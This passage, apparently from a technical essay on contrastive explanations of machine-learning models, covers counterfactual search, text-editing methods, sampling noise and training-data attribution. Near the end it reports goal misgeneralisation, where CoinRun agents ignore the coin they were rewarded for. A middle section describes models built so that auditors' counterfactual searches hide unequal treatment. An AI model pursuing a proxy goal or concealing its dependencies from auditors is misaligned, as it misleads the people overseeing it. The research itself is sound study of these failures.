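The term f_neg is the original class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, with a lower limit so that overshooting doesn't improve the objective. The next two terms keep the addition small and confine it to a few features. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress typical inputs and rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual inputs badly, so the last term penalises additions that make the input look unlike real data. The constants c, β and γ set the relative weights of the terms. The search covers only additions and must be run again for every input. If an autoencoder is used, it must also be trained.

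For a handwritten 3, the method found a short horizontal line at the top that would have turned the classification into a 5. Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried it, without an autoencoder, on a network that sorts a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor but was for a risky type of goods. Its pertinent negative was that the vendor was not on any list of forbidden parties. Experts who reviewed 45 invoices accepted 94.7% of the pertinent negatives, which suggests the explanations were plausible. Better evidence that they were true of the network is that adding the missing features changed its classification every time.

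The method sets the foil automatically, using whichever other class is easiest to reach. The medium-risk invoice was closer to high risk than to low risk, so the explanation covers why it was rated medium rather than high. An employee who wanted to know why it wasn't rated low would get an answer to a different question, as in the Sutton example. Putting a chosen foil into f_neg would solve this, although additions alone might not change the output to that foil.

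### Rewriting text until the answer changes

A search can change an income by a small amount, but not a word, so methods for text propose whole rewrites and test them. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, use a second language model as an editor. They first train it to fill in blanked-out words, given the label the finished text should have. To explain a classification, their method, MiCE, blanks out the words with the highest gradient scores, so it uses attribution to decide where to edit. It then gives the editor the foil as the label and runs the classifier on the results. It tries blanking out different shares of the text, up to 55%, and keeps the three most promising rewrites for the next round. It stops when the classifier outputs the foil, or after three rounds.

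In one reading exercise, a letter-writer promises to meet Ann at the train station, and the model answers that Ann will travel by train. When MiCE edits the letter so that the writer promises to meet her at her home on foot, the answer changes to "on foot". MiCE found an edit that produced the foil for every film review tested, for 99% of newsgroup posts and for 91.5% to 94.5% of reading questions, depending on how Ross and colleagues trained the editor. The edits changed between 17% and 34% of the words on average. Each round after the first required 180 rewrites and 180 classifier runs, and MiCE took about 15 seconds on a film review of about 230 tokens.

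One of the smallest edits exposed a fault in the film-review classifier. When MiCE changed the rating at the end of a warm review from 7/10 to 4/10, the classifier's output switched from positive to negative, even though the review was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 reviews where changing at most 5% of the text had switched the output. When the foil was "positive", MiCE removed low ratings and inserted high ones more often than their frequency in the reviews would predict, and it did the reverse when the foil was "negative". The classifier had apparently learned to rely on the numerical rating, which could outweigh the rest of the text.

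A classifier has a fixed list of outputs, so specifying a foil is easy, but a chatbot's answer could have been different in countless ways. *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) deals with this by scoring how much the response to an edited prompt differs from the original response. Its method, CELL, looks for the fewest replacements in the prompt that move the score past a chosen threshold. One of the scores uses another language model to estimate how likely the new response is to contradict the old one. In the paper's example, Llama-3.1-8B answered a question about right-wing conservatism by suggesting that political trends are complex, and it gave the opposite answer when asked only about conservatism. The foil here is any response that contradicts the original, so the explanation depends on which responses the scoring model rates as contradictions.

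CELL needs no access to the model's internals, but it must generate a new response to test each edit. A simple version tries replacing each piece of the prompt, keeps the best replacement and repeats with the remaining pieces. For n pieces, that can take n(n + 1)/2 responses, or 1,275 for a prompt of 50 words replaced one at a time. CELL instead limits the number of responses and divides them between trying new edits and improving the best edits so far. On short prompts about moral questions, it found a contradicting response for 58% to 79% of prompts, depending on the model and the size of the pieces. Asking a language model to propose the edited prompt directly produced far fewer contradictions. CELL found a less helpful response, as judged by another scoring model, for 88% to 95% of prompts. If the model draws its words at random, a response may also change by chance, regardless of the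 edit.

### The smallest change and the shortest reason

These methods all look for small changes to the input. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) uses formal logic to show that the smallest change and the shortest reason can differ. In its example, one rule classifies a bird as a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. Another classifies it as a seagull if it has no pouch, is under a metre in size, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The bird in question is large and has a pouch, a white body, webbed feet and no grey wing. The contrastive question is why it is a pelican rather than a seagull.

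The smallest change that would make the pelican a seagull is to remove its pouch and shrink it. Size doesn't affect whether the bird is a pelican, since a small bird with a pouch would be one too. The answer includes size only because a bird this large would not be a seagull. On Miller's definition, size would not be part of the contrastive reason, because it is not a cause of the fact that the bird is a pelican. Removing only the pouch would leave a bird that is neither a pelican nor a seagull.

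Geibinger and colleagues' other definition compares the shortest reasons for each output. The bird is a pelican because it has a pouch, and it would have been a seagull with no pouch, a small body and a grey wing. The grey wing wasn't necessary, since the bird's white body and webbed feet would have been enough, but "grey wing" makes a shorter reason. The shortest pair of reasons therefore requires changing the bird more than necessary. In both definitions, the answer has a part specific to the fact, a part specific to the foil and a part they share. The answer must be as short as possible in total, and among equally short answers, the best is the one with the largest shared part.

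Finding such answers exactly can be very hard. For simplified versions of both problems, in which inputs and answers are lists of yes-or-no features, Geibinger and colleagues prove that deciding whether an answer of a given length exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Even checking a proposed reason may be slow, unlike checking a finished sudoku, because the reason has to guarantee the output for every combination of the features it leaves out. Thirty omitted features have more than a billion combinations. The hardness result describes the worst case, and small cases are manageable. The demonstrations use decision trees with four to seven yes-or-no conditions. A language model's prompt is far too large for an exhaustive search, so MiCE and CELL search only some of the possible edits and return the best one they find.

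A verbal summary can misstate even an exact answer. For one iris, the program's answer was that the flower was versicolor rather than virginica because its petals were at most 1.65 cm wide. According to the paper's verbal summary, longer petals would have made it virginica, but by the paper's own formulas, that change alone would have left it versicolor.

### Several equally good answers

If years employed has exactly twice the spread of income, the refused applicant's two routes to approval and every mixture of them are equally close, so the search returns whichever it happens to reach. Different edits to a text can also produce the same change in output. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with human editors on 76 film reviews where the human edits had also changed the classifier's output. MiCE altered only about 30% of the words that people had altered.

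Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, found by starting the search from different random points. This gives people a choice of advice, and a complete list would also show why the model gave its output. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) defines a contrastive explanation as a set of feature values that can change the prediction if they change, with no unnecessary members. For the refused applicant, income is one such set and years employed is another. As Geibinger and colleagues explain, feature values that guarantee an output must include at least one member of every such set. So the applicant's income of 3 and her 2 years of work guarantee the refusal together, but neither does alone. The complete list of minimal changes therefore gives the full reason for the refusal, while either change alone gives only half of it.

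A search that can change several features at once also handles the applicant with both a bad postcode and heavy debts, because it finds the pair without a tester having to guess it. Listing every minimal change can be hard, however, because the number of such changes can grow exponentially with the number of features.

Another remedy is a rule for choosing among the answers. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) proposes one for description logics, which are formal languages for reasoning about categories. It points out that separate explanations of the fact and the foil may have no features in common, which leaves no way to say which contrast is best. It therefore defines how the two explanations can share features and ranks the contrasts by a stated criterion. Geibinger and colleagues' preference for short answers with a large shared part is another such rule. These rules make the answer definite,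 but the person who writes the rule decides what to prefer, just as the choice of distance decided between income and years.

### Edits that nobody would call a reason

When the same kind of search is applied to photographs, it finds changes that people can barely see but that give the picture a completely different label. Researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations, and Wachter and colleagues acknowledged that they are the same thing as counterfactuals under a suitable measure of distance. They suspected that the altered pictures fall slightly outside the range of real images. They thought a counterfactual has to be a possible input as well as a close one, and they did not think the method was ready for explaining image classifiers.

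Most of the repairs steer the search toward realistic inputs. For the law students, Wachter and colleagues had to stop the search from setting race to 0.3 or −0.4, because the data contained only 0 and 1. For a model of diabetes risk, they kept every feature within the range seen in the training data. Dhurandhar and colleagues used an autoencoder for a similar purpose with images, and the editing models in MiCE and CELL fill the gaps with ordinary language. MiCE's rewrites were about as predictable to a separate language model as the original texts.

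But a more realistic edit does not necessarily describe the model more accurately. If an image classifier depends on patterns too faint for people to see, a search that excludes them will miss part of what determines the output. The result also depends on the editor. With the same classifier, the editor needed to change 36% of the words in a film review without the special training and 17% with it. The size of an edit therefore shows how much change was enough for that editor, and a better one might have needed less.

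Each changed value can also be plausible even if the applicant can't achieve the combination. Suppose the refused applicant raises her income to 4 by moving to a new employer, and the lender counts only years in the current job. Her years drop to 0, her score is 8 again, and the lender refuses her again. The counterfactual was true of the model with her years held fixed, but it was bad advice. Wachter and colleagues deliberately treat features as independent because few lenders could build an accurate causal model of their applicants' lives or explain it to them.

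Limiting the search to features that a person can change gives better advice, but the explanation can then omit a feature that affected the output. Wachter and colleagues' sample included two black students with below-average predictions. In the closest counterfactuals with average predictions, both had higher LSAT scores and were white, which shows that the network's output depended on race. If the search could not change race, the students would have learned only that they needed higher exam scores. Race did not change in the counterfactuals for the three white students, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that race was irrelevant to their predictions.

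### Models built to mislead the search

A model's owner can also exploit the search for counterfactuals. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that appear to treat two groups equally when an auditor compares the changes each group needs for a better outcome. The owner can secretly give one group a much easier route by making a small, fixed change to its members' data. In their example, adding half a year to a man's age leads the search to a much smaller change that would get him the loan. On data about loans and violent crime, this adjustment made the needed changes 2 to 20 times smaller, and they report no loss of accuracy.

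The trick works because these searches improve a candidate step by step and stop when no small step helps. They can therefore stop at a local minimum, which is better than everything nearby but not the best overall. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) describes how a model's owner can arrange these minima so that the searches for two almost identical applicants stop at very different points. Slack and colleagues found that three measures made the search more robust: adding noise to its starting point, letting it change fewer features and using a simpler model. Letting it change fewer features has the same drawback that arose with race, because the omitted feature may be the one that matters.

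The model does approve the changed application that the manipulated search returns, as the auditor can confirm by rerunning it, but the claim that no smaller change would have worked is false. An exact search could prevent this error, but Geibinger and colleagues' result shows how much computation an exact search can require. An auditor who can't run one should treat the distance to any counterfactual as an upper limit on the smallest change needed, and should be wary of comparing groups by such distances.

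### From a flip to a consideration

If the model outputs the foil when rerun on the edited input, the edit passes the dependence test, however the search found it. This result applies only to the edit as a whole. If an edit changes twenty words, fifteen of those changes may have made no difference, and MiCE does not guarantee otherwise, so a careful tester would undo the changes one at a time and rerun the model after each.

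One flip is also not enough to identify what the model responded to. Changing 7/10 to 4/10 alters a digit, a fraction and the reviewer's overall verdict. If changing "seven out of ten" to "four out of ten" also flips the output, the verdict becomes a more likely cause. If changing "seven actors" to "four actors" flips it too, the classifier is probably responding to the number wherever it appears. The pattern across Ross and colleagues' 902 reviews is better evidence that the model relies on ratings than the single edit is, because it covers many ratings in different reviews.

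Even a perfect record of a model's behaviour would not show how it reached its outputs. Two lending models could make identical decisions in different ways. One doubles the applicant's income, adds her years employed and compares the total with 10. The other looks up her income and years employed in an enormous table of stored decisions. Every counterfactual that is true of one is true of the other, but only the first has a running total in which a higher income can make up for less experience. Flipping the decision by raising her income therefore doesn't show that the model represented income as a consideration in favour of approval. To tell the two models apart, a researcher would have to examine their internal computations, for example by patching the running total.

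## Can a randomly sampled output have a contrastive reason?

Testing whether an edit flips the output is simplest when the model always produces its most probable output, but chatbots usually draw their words at random. Suppose a prompt gives answer A a probability of 0.6 and answer B a probability of 0.4, and one run produces A and the next produces B. Both runs had the same prompt, parameters, logits and probabilities, so none of these can explain why the first run produced A rather than B.

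How often this happens depends partly on a setting called temperature. The software divides every logit by the temperature before converting the logits to probabilities. If A has a logit of 1.0 and B has 0.6, a temperature of 1 gives them probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.4. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises A's probability to 0.98, and raising it to 2 lowers A's probability to 0.55. Many systems also discard all but the most probable tokens before drawing. A discarded foil could not have come up in any run, and that explains the contrast. The difficulty remains for foils that the same prompt could have produced.

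### Explaining a chance event

David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation* (1986), noticed that people readily explain chance events but also think of chance as one thing happening rather than another for no reason. He argued that they are right on both counts because these are answers to different questions. The question "Why did A happen?" is about A's causal history, and even a chance event has one. For a sampled output, that history includes the prompt and the training that set the model's parameters. "Why did A happen rather than B?" is about how A's history differs from the one B would have had. If the process is truly random, there is no difference, so this second question has no positive answer. Lewis held that this is true whatever the probabilities, even if A's was 0.99.

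Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, called this kind of position "an untenable compromise". If we can explain an event that might not have happened, he argued, we can also explain why it happened rather than an alternative. Elliott Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, sets out Hitchcock's condition. Leaving out the background assumptions, a factor X is relevant to the contrast if

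P(fact | X, and either fact or foil) ≠ P(fact | either fact or foil)

For our example, we set aside every run that gave neither A nor B and ask whether X changes A's share of the remaining runs. If X is a phrase in the prompt that raises that share from 0.1 to 0.6, it helps explain why the model gave A rather than B.

Sober objects that anything that changes A's share also changes B's. The phrase would therefore be just as relevant if the model had produced B and someone had asked why it produced B rather than A, so as a reason it fails the variation test. Sober proposes that X must be a cause of both the fact and the foil's not happening, and must make the fact more probable than the foil. On his account, a coin's bias towards heads can explain why it landed heads rather than tails, but if it lands tails, the bias can't explain that. If 20% of the balls in an urn are green and 80% are red,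 the urn's contents explain why someone drew a green ball rather than a purple one, but not why they drew a green ball rather than a red one.

In a thousand runs of our prompt, the probabilities would then explain the roughly 600 As but not the roughly 400 Bs. Lewis could reply that A also had a probability of 0.6 in the runs that yielded B, so that probability can't be what made the difference in the runs that yielded A. That seems right when the probabilities are as close as 0.6 and 0.4. But Sober also suggests measuring the strength of an explanation by the difference between the two probabilities. This is only 0.2 for A against B, but it is nearly 0.6 if the foil is an output with a probability of 0.001. Many foils that people have in mind will be improbable outputs like this one, and for those the random draw matters much less.

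### Explaining the probability instead

One way around the problem is to ask why A's probability was 0.6 rather than 0.1. Railton's *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation* (1978) argued that explaining a chance event means describing the mechanism that gave it its probability, whether or not we should have expected it. In Lewis's summary, an ideal explanation of this type derives the probability from laws and particular facts, then adds that the event happened.

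A language model's prompt and parameters fix the probabilities of its possible outputs before one is drawn, so attribution and counterfactual methods can explain those probabilities. Suppose that deleting a phrase from the prompt lowers A's probability from 0.6 to 0.1 and raises B's from 0.4 to 0.9. The phrase multiplies the odds of A against B by 13.5, whichever output is drawn. Someone who can't see the probabilities can estimate them from repeated runs, as experiments on the rate of a behaviour do. About a dozen runs with the phrase and a dozen without it would usually reveal the drop from 0.6 to 0.1, but detecting a drop to 0.55 with 80% reliability would take about 1,500 runs of each.

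However, this approach changes the question. Suppose a lender's model randomly refuses 40% of applicants with a certain set of figures. A refused applicant can learn which figures made her risk of refusal 40% rather than 10%, and that may help her with her next application. But if her neighbour had identical figures and was approved, the explanation applies to him too, so it can't explain why she was refused and he wasn't.

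### Counting the draw as a cause

The two applicants' runs did differ in one respect, the "random" numbers they used. Computers usually calculate each of these numbers from a stored internal state, using a formula. If we include the numbers among the causes, the output is no longer a matter of chance, and Lewis's argument does not apply.

The Gumbel-max method adds a separate random number, called noise, to each option's logit and outputs the option with the highest total. To generate each noise value, the software picks a number u uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log u), which follows a Gumbel distribution. With this noise, each option is chosen with exactly its ordinary probability.

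In the table below, the noise in the first three rows is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B.

| Case | Total for A | Total for B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 | A |
| Edit raises B's logit to 1.2 | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 | A |
| Edit raises B's logit to 1.5 | 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 | B |
| Original prompt, new noise | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5 | B |

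The dependence test now has a definite answer for a single run. The larger edit would have produced the foil and the smaller one would not, although the smaller edit makes B the more probable option. The last row shows a run in which B won only because of its noise. The true answer to "why B rather than A?" in that run is the random numbers, which are a cause but not a consideration in favour of anything. Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, argued against Lewis that a chance event can have a substantial explanation and still, in a sense, happen for no reason. B's win in this run is a good candidate for that description, even though the computer's random numbers had causes of their own.

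Often nobody has recorded the noise, but the output carries some information about it. If the model produced A, B's noise can't have exceeded A's by more than 0.4. Under the larger edit, the model produces B unless B's noise is more than 0.5 below A's. Both conditions hold in about 22% of all runs, or 37% of the runs that yield A, so there is a 37% chance that the edit would have changed this particular A into B. A fresh run of the edited prompt yields B 62% of the time, but that figure describes the edited prompt in general, not the run that someone asked about.

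### Replaying the noise in real models

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, built a Gumbel-max sampler for two small language models and stored the state of the random number generator at each token, so they could reuse the same noise after an edit. In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a sad story about Captain Lyra's search for a magical island. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words, but with the original noise it stayed the same until she sighted the island, then moved towards a happy ending in which she is reunited with a lost love. The name therefore affected the ending, although people would not normally call it a reason for either ending. Across 4,000 edited replies to ordinary questions, reusing the noise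 kept the later text closer to the original than drawing new noise did.

Chatzi and colleagues also asked Llama to invent census records, then switched each person's sex and generated the records again with the same random noise. Most of the men's incomes stayed the same or fell after the switch, and most of the women's stayed the same or rose. Comparing the median incomes of men and women in the original records would have missed this effect, because the medians were the same.

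Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, changed the model instead of the prompt. They edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome, then asked how the edited model would have written 75 sentences in which the original had placed the museum in Paris. Much as in the 37% calculation, they inferred noise that could have produced each finished sentence. With that noise, 54.6% of the edited model's sentences mentioned Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. Other parts of the sentences changed too, as small differences in early tokens quickly accumulated.

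*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this sort of inference always raises the probability of the token the model produced. In our example, the model has a 63% chance of still producing A after the larger edit, but a 38% chance of producing it in a fresh run. This is reasonable if A still means the same thing. But if the edit swaps the answers in a multiple-choice question, A now stands for what used to be B, so raising the probability of A favours the opposite answer.

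### Other noise, other answers

The probabilities alone don't determine what the model would have produced under an edit. Another standard sampling method places the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and picks the option where a single random number lands. It produces every output as often as Gumbel-max does. Suppose the order is C, A, B, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. A random number of 0.65 falls in A's stretch, which runs from 0.25 to 0.70. If an edit to the prompt rules out C but leaves the odds between A and B unchanged, the probabilities become 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A's stretch now runs from 0 to 0.60, so the same random number selects B.

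Under Gumbel-max, ruling out C could never turn A into B, because A's total was already higher than B's and would stay higher without C. More generally, the method never switches to an option unless the edit has raised that option's odds relative to the original output. Chatzi and colleagues consider this property, called counterfactual stability, desirable for text. With the line method, they found that replaying the random numbers kept the text closer to the original than a fresh run did, but not as close as with Gumbel-max. They also acknowledge other researchers' argument that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application.

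The correct answer for a given run depends on how the software drew the output. Chatzi and colleagues' sampler used Gumbel noise, so their replays show what that system would have produced. Ravfogel and colleagues inferred Gumbel noise for text they had generated with ordinary sampling. They defend this choice as simple and long used in research on human decisions, but it is still an assumption about the mechanism. If we know only a model's probabilities and its output, a contrastive question about that output may have several equally good answers.

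### Reasons for an answer that came from the draw

Chatzi and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented exchange in which a user asks a model for its favourite colour. The model answers that it is blue, the colour of the sea, and in the counterfactual version it answers purple, the colour of lavender. Because the model adds each token to its input before producing the next, it fits the rest of its reply to whichever colour was randomly drawn. The explanation easily passes the variation test, but it gives no evidence that the sea influenced the draw.

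Suppose someone asks a model whether to lend to an applicant with a high income and a short time in her job, and the model begins its reply with "approve" with probability 0.6 and "refuse" with probability 0.4. If it draws "approve", it will probably go on to mention her income, and if it draws "refuse", her short employment. Both reasons may be accurate about the probabilities. A low income might have cut the chance of approval to 0.1, and ten years in the job might have raised it to 0.9. But the prompt included her income and time in the job whichever word the model drew, and an applicant who reads only one reply can't tell that the model could easily have given the other. Asking the question several times would reveal this.

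### Temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness but hides how close B's logit was to A's, because the software then picks A, the option with the highest logit, every time. An explanation of that output would also be about a different system from the one most people use, since developers often prefer random sampling for the quality of the text.

Even then, the output can vary, because computers round the results of additions and the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits. In standard double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A server may group the additions inside a model differently depending on how many users' requests it is processing together. This changes the logits only slightly, but if the top two options are almost tied, it can change which one the model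 picks, and all the later text may then change too. Replaying recorded noise can fail for the same reason. In such cases, a user may have got A rather than B because of how many other people were using the server at the time.

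## Where do contrastive reasons fail for a policy shaped by training?

A random draw selects the model's output according to probabilities that training has already set. Those probabilities usually favour whatever earned a reward in training, but training can have this effect without the model comparing rewards when it runs. Saying that the model chose A rather than B because A has the higher reward can therefore mislead, since a person who gives this kind of reason for choosing between two job offers usually means that she compared the pay.

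### A policy with two actions

Take a model with a fixed input and two possible actions, A and B. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. A pays 1 and B pays nothing. The training program uses a policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning. It lets the model act, observes the reward, and makes the action just taken more probable in proportion to that reward. If the model takes A and receives a reward of R, a step of size η changes the logits by

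change in z_A = η · R · (1 − p_A)

change in z_B = −η · R · p_B

With R and η both equal to 1, the logits become 0.5 and −0.5, a gap of 1, which gives A a probability of about 0.73. If the model had taken B, the reward would have been 0 and the logits would have stayed the same.

If we stop training and then reverse the payoffs, so that B's is 1 and A's is 0, the model still takes A 73% of the time. The payoffs affected the logits only during training, through R, and the finished model neither stores them nor receives them as input. "Because A has the higher payoff" therefore fails the dependence test, even before the reversal, when A does have the higher payoff. "Because A had the higher payoff in training" passes a version of the test in which we change the payoffs before training and then train the model again.

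If training continued after the reversal, the policy would adapt only once the model happened to take B. Until then it would keep taking A, receive nothing and stay the same. The first time it took B, a single training step would cut A's probability from 0.73 to about 0.39. By contrast, a model that receives both payoffs in its input and has learned to take the action with the higher one would switch as soon as the payoffs were reversed, so "because A pays more" could be true of that model's output.

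The same mistake can occur with language models. Developers often train them against a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people will prefer. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) argues that if the trained model gives a certain response, the reward model must assign that response a high reward, so explaining the reward is enough to explain the response. But the two-action model still produces B, which earned nothing, 27% of the time. When it produces A, the reward explains why training favoured A, but doesn't identify a consideration at work when the model responds.

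### Two contrasts

The philosopher Fred Dretske, in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. A triggering cause sets off an event, and a structuring cause explains why that trigger has that effect. When a room gets cold, the drop in temperature triggers the boiler. The structuring cause is the work of the electrician who connected the thermostat to the boiler. The temperature explains why the boiler came on at six rather than at five, while the wiring explains why the cold turned on the boiler rather than opening the garage door.

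An input triggers a trained model's output, and training determines which output that input triggers. Someone who asks "Why A rather than B?" may therefore want to know what difference the input made or what difference the training made. To answer the question about the input, we keep the parameters fixed, change the input and run the model again. To answer the one about training, we keep the input fixed, change the training and see what the new model does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat explaining something as finding what made the difference to it, and both questions can have true answers of this kind. A contrastive reason fails when it cites training to someone who asked how the output depended on the input.

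Dretske thought that structuring causes could involve reasons, because learning could give an animal's inner states a role as reasons. If an animal learned to approach when in a certain inner state because that state indicates food, then what the state indicates helps explain the approach. Some trained models may have states like this. The two-action model doesn't, because its input never varies and nothing inside it indicates the reward for each action.

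### Tracing an output to its training data

Training-data attribution tries to answer the question about training by estimating how an output would have changed if the training data had been different. The most direct method is to remove an example, train again and compare the outputs. This would require a separate training run for every example, which *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls infeasible. Many researchers instead use influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one training example e slightly more weight:

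effect on f ≈ −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(e)

Here f is the quantity to be explained and L(e) is the model's error on example e. The two gradients show how f and the error change with each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes how the total training error curves around the trained parameters. If we set f to the fact's logit minus the foil's, the score becomes contrastive and shows which examples favoured the fact over the foil. For a large model, H is too big to compute in full, so practical methods approximate it or avoid it.

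Estimates of how training data affected an output can be poor. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites research that found influence functions fragile, numerically unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies of language models in which the estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a common check is to retrain models on random subsets of the data and see whether the estimates predict their outputs. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

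Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, because the model's own actions determine what data it learns from next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to remove an experience. Both leave out the experience's update, but replay keeps all the later data unchanged, while recollection lets the altered model act again and gather new data.

Suppose the two-action model takes A twice in training, which raises A's probability to 0.82. If we replay the second step without the first update, A's probability ends at 0.73, so the first reward contributed 0.09. If we instead recollect the second step's data, the model chooses its action again. Without the first update, it would take B half the time and learn nothing from it, so A's probability would end at 0.62 on average. With the first update, the average is 0.80, so by this measure the first reward contributed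 0.18, twice as much. Rege gives an example in which the two measures have opposite signs, and proves that replay alone cannot in general recover the result of recollection. In some simple settings where the model affects later data only through known action probabilities, we can recover that result from the log.

Methods for larger agents cover less than this. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) introduced data attribution for agents that learn from their own ongoing experience, but its method scores only the most recent batch of training records. *RL-IF* (2026) extends the idea across several rounds of training.

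For a very small agent, the replay calculation can be exact. In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trained an agent to drive in a simulator. The agent used a table of estimated values for each action in each situation and took the action with the highest value. They logged every update to the table, so they could rebuild it with any chosen experiences left out. The full agent reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. The agent rebuilt without any experience from the last stage of training that involved a collision, a road departure or a smaller hazard did not reach the goal from any of them.

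Irfan and colleagues then explained 47 individual decisions, using as the foil the action that an altered agent had taken shortly before it failed. They searched for the smallest group of bad experiences they had to remove, or strip of penalties, to change the full agent's choice. In 46 cases the agent then chose the foil, and for 25 decisions changing one experience was enough. In one example, the agent steered left and braked rather than accelerating straight ahead, because accelerating in the same situation had taken it off the road in training episode 435. In the agent's table, braking leads by 6.14 with that experience in the log, while accelerating leads by 1.49 without it. If the experience stays but its penalty is removed, braking still leads by 0.48, so neither the penalty nor the rest of the experience accounts for the whole difference.

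These replay results do not show what the agent would have tried next if episode 435 had gone differently. A neural network would also be much harder to analyze this way, because each update changes parameters that affect many situations. But the example gives two true answers to the same contrastive question. The road departure in episode 435 explains how braking came to have the higher value, and the higher value explains why the agent braked.

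### What the agent compares when it acts

An agent that acts on estimated values compares its options, but a single number per action gives little information about why one is better. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues) splits that number by training a separate estimate for each type of reward. The agent adds up the estimates and takes the action with the highest total. To explain a choice, the method subtracts the foil's estimate from the fact's for each type of reward. Here are invented figures for a delivery robot that takes the street rather than the park.

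| Type of reward | Street minus park |
|---|---|
| Time | +6 |
| Battery | +5 |
| Smooth surface | +1 |
| Collisions | −7 |
| Noise | −2 |

The street wins by 3. To keep the explanation short, the method finds the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Time and battery are enough, with 11 against 9. It then adds just enough disadvantages to show that both advantages are needed. Collisions are enough, because their 7 outweighs the 6 from time alone. So the robot takes the street because the street saves time and battery, despite the greater risk of a collision. These reasons pass the dependence test, because the park would win by 2 without the battery advantage. The street would still win without its smoother surface, which the explanation leaves out.

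A reason can be operative in this way and still rest on a false estimate. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested an older training method on a small grid containing gold and treasure. Directly below the treasure, the agent kept moving right into a wall until the episode ended. Its decomposed values predicted extra gold from every action except moving up to collect the treasure, which would have ended the episode. The method had estimated the value of gold as if the agent would afterwards do whatever was best for gold, which it never did. The agent's choice rested on the gold estimate even though no gold ever came. Juozapaitis and colleagues corrected this by training every estimate on the action with the highest total value.

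Other methods describe what each choice would lead to. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) turns a user's question into a second policy. If the user asks why an agent goes up and then right, rather than right to the wall and then up, the method adds a bonus to the actions the user proposed, which yields a policy that tries to follow them. It then simulates both policies and reports outcomes that only one of them leads to, such as falling into a trap. The 82 people surveyed tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to explanations of a single action.

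The simulation needs a model of how actions change the world, and van der Waa and colleagues suggest training a separate one if necessary. The explanation may then be accurate about the traps even though the agent never predicted them. If the agent acts by comparing estimated values, the traps may at least have affected those values. Many agents instead use a policy network, which maps each situation directly to action probabilities without comparing such values. An outsider can still calculate what A and B would each lead to, and this may be useful advice, but the network may never have made that comparison.

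Contrastive explanations aren't always better for users either. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) found in a user study that people often preferred complete explanations of a policy. Complete explanations that were reasonably short never did worse than contrastive ones.

### Two reasons that coincide in training

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and is rewarded for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right. If someone asks why a trained agent moves right rather than left, the answers "because the coin is there" and "because it always moves right" fit the training levels equally well. Tracing the behaviour back to the training data wouldn't show which answer is correct, because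 the agent both moved right and reached the coin in every rewarded episode.

Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin at random. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues something other than what the reward was for. The coin's reward explains why training produced an agent that moves right, but the agent moved right regardless of where the coin was.

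An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often, so results like these need a baseline. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests the standard agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

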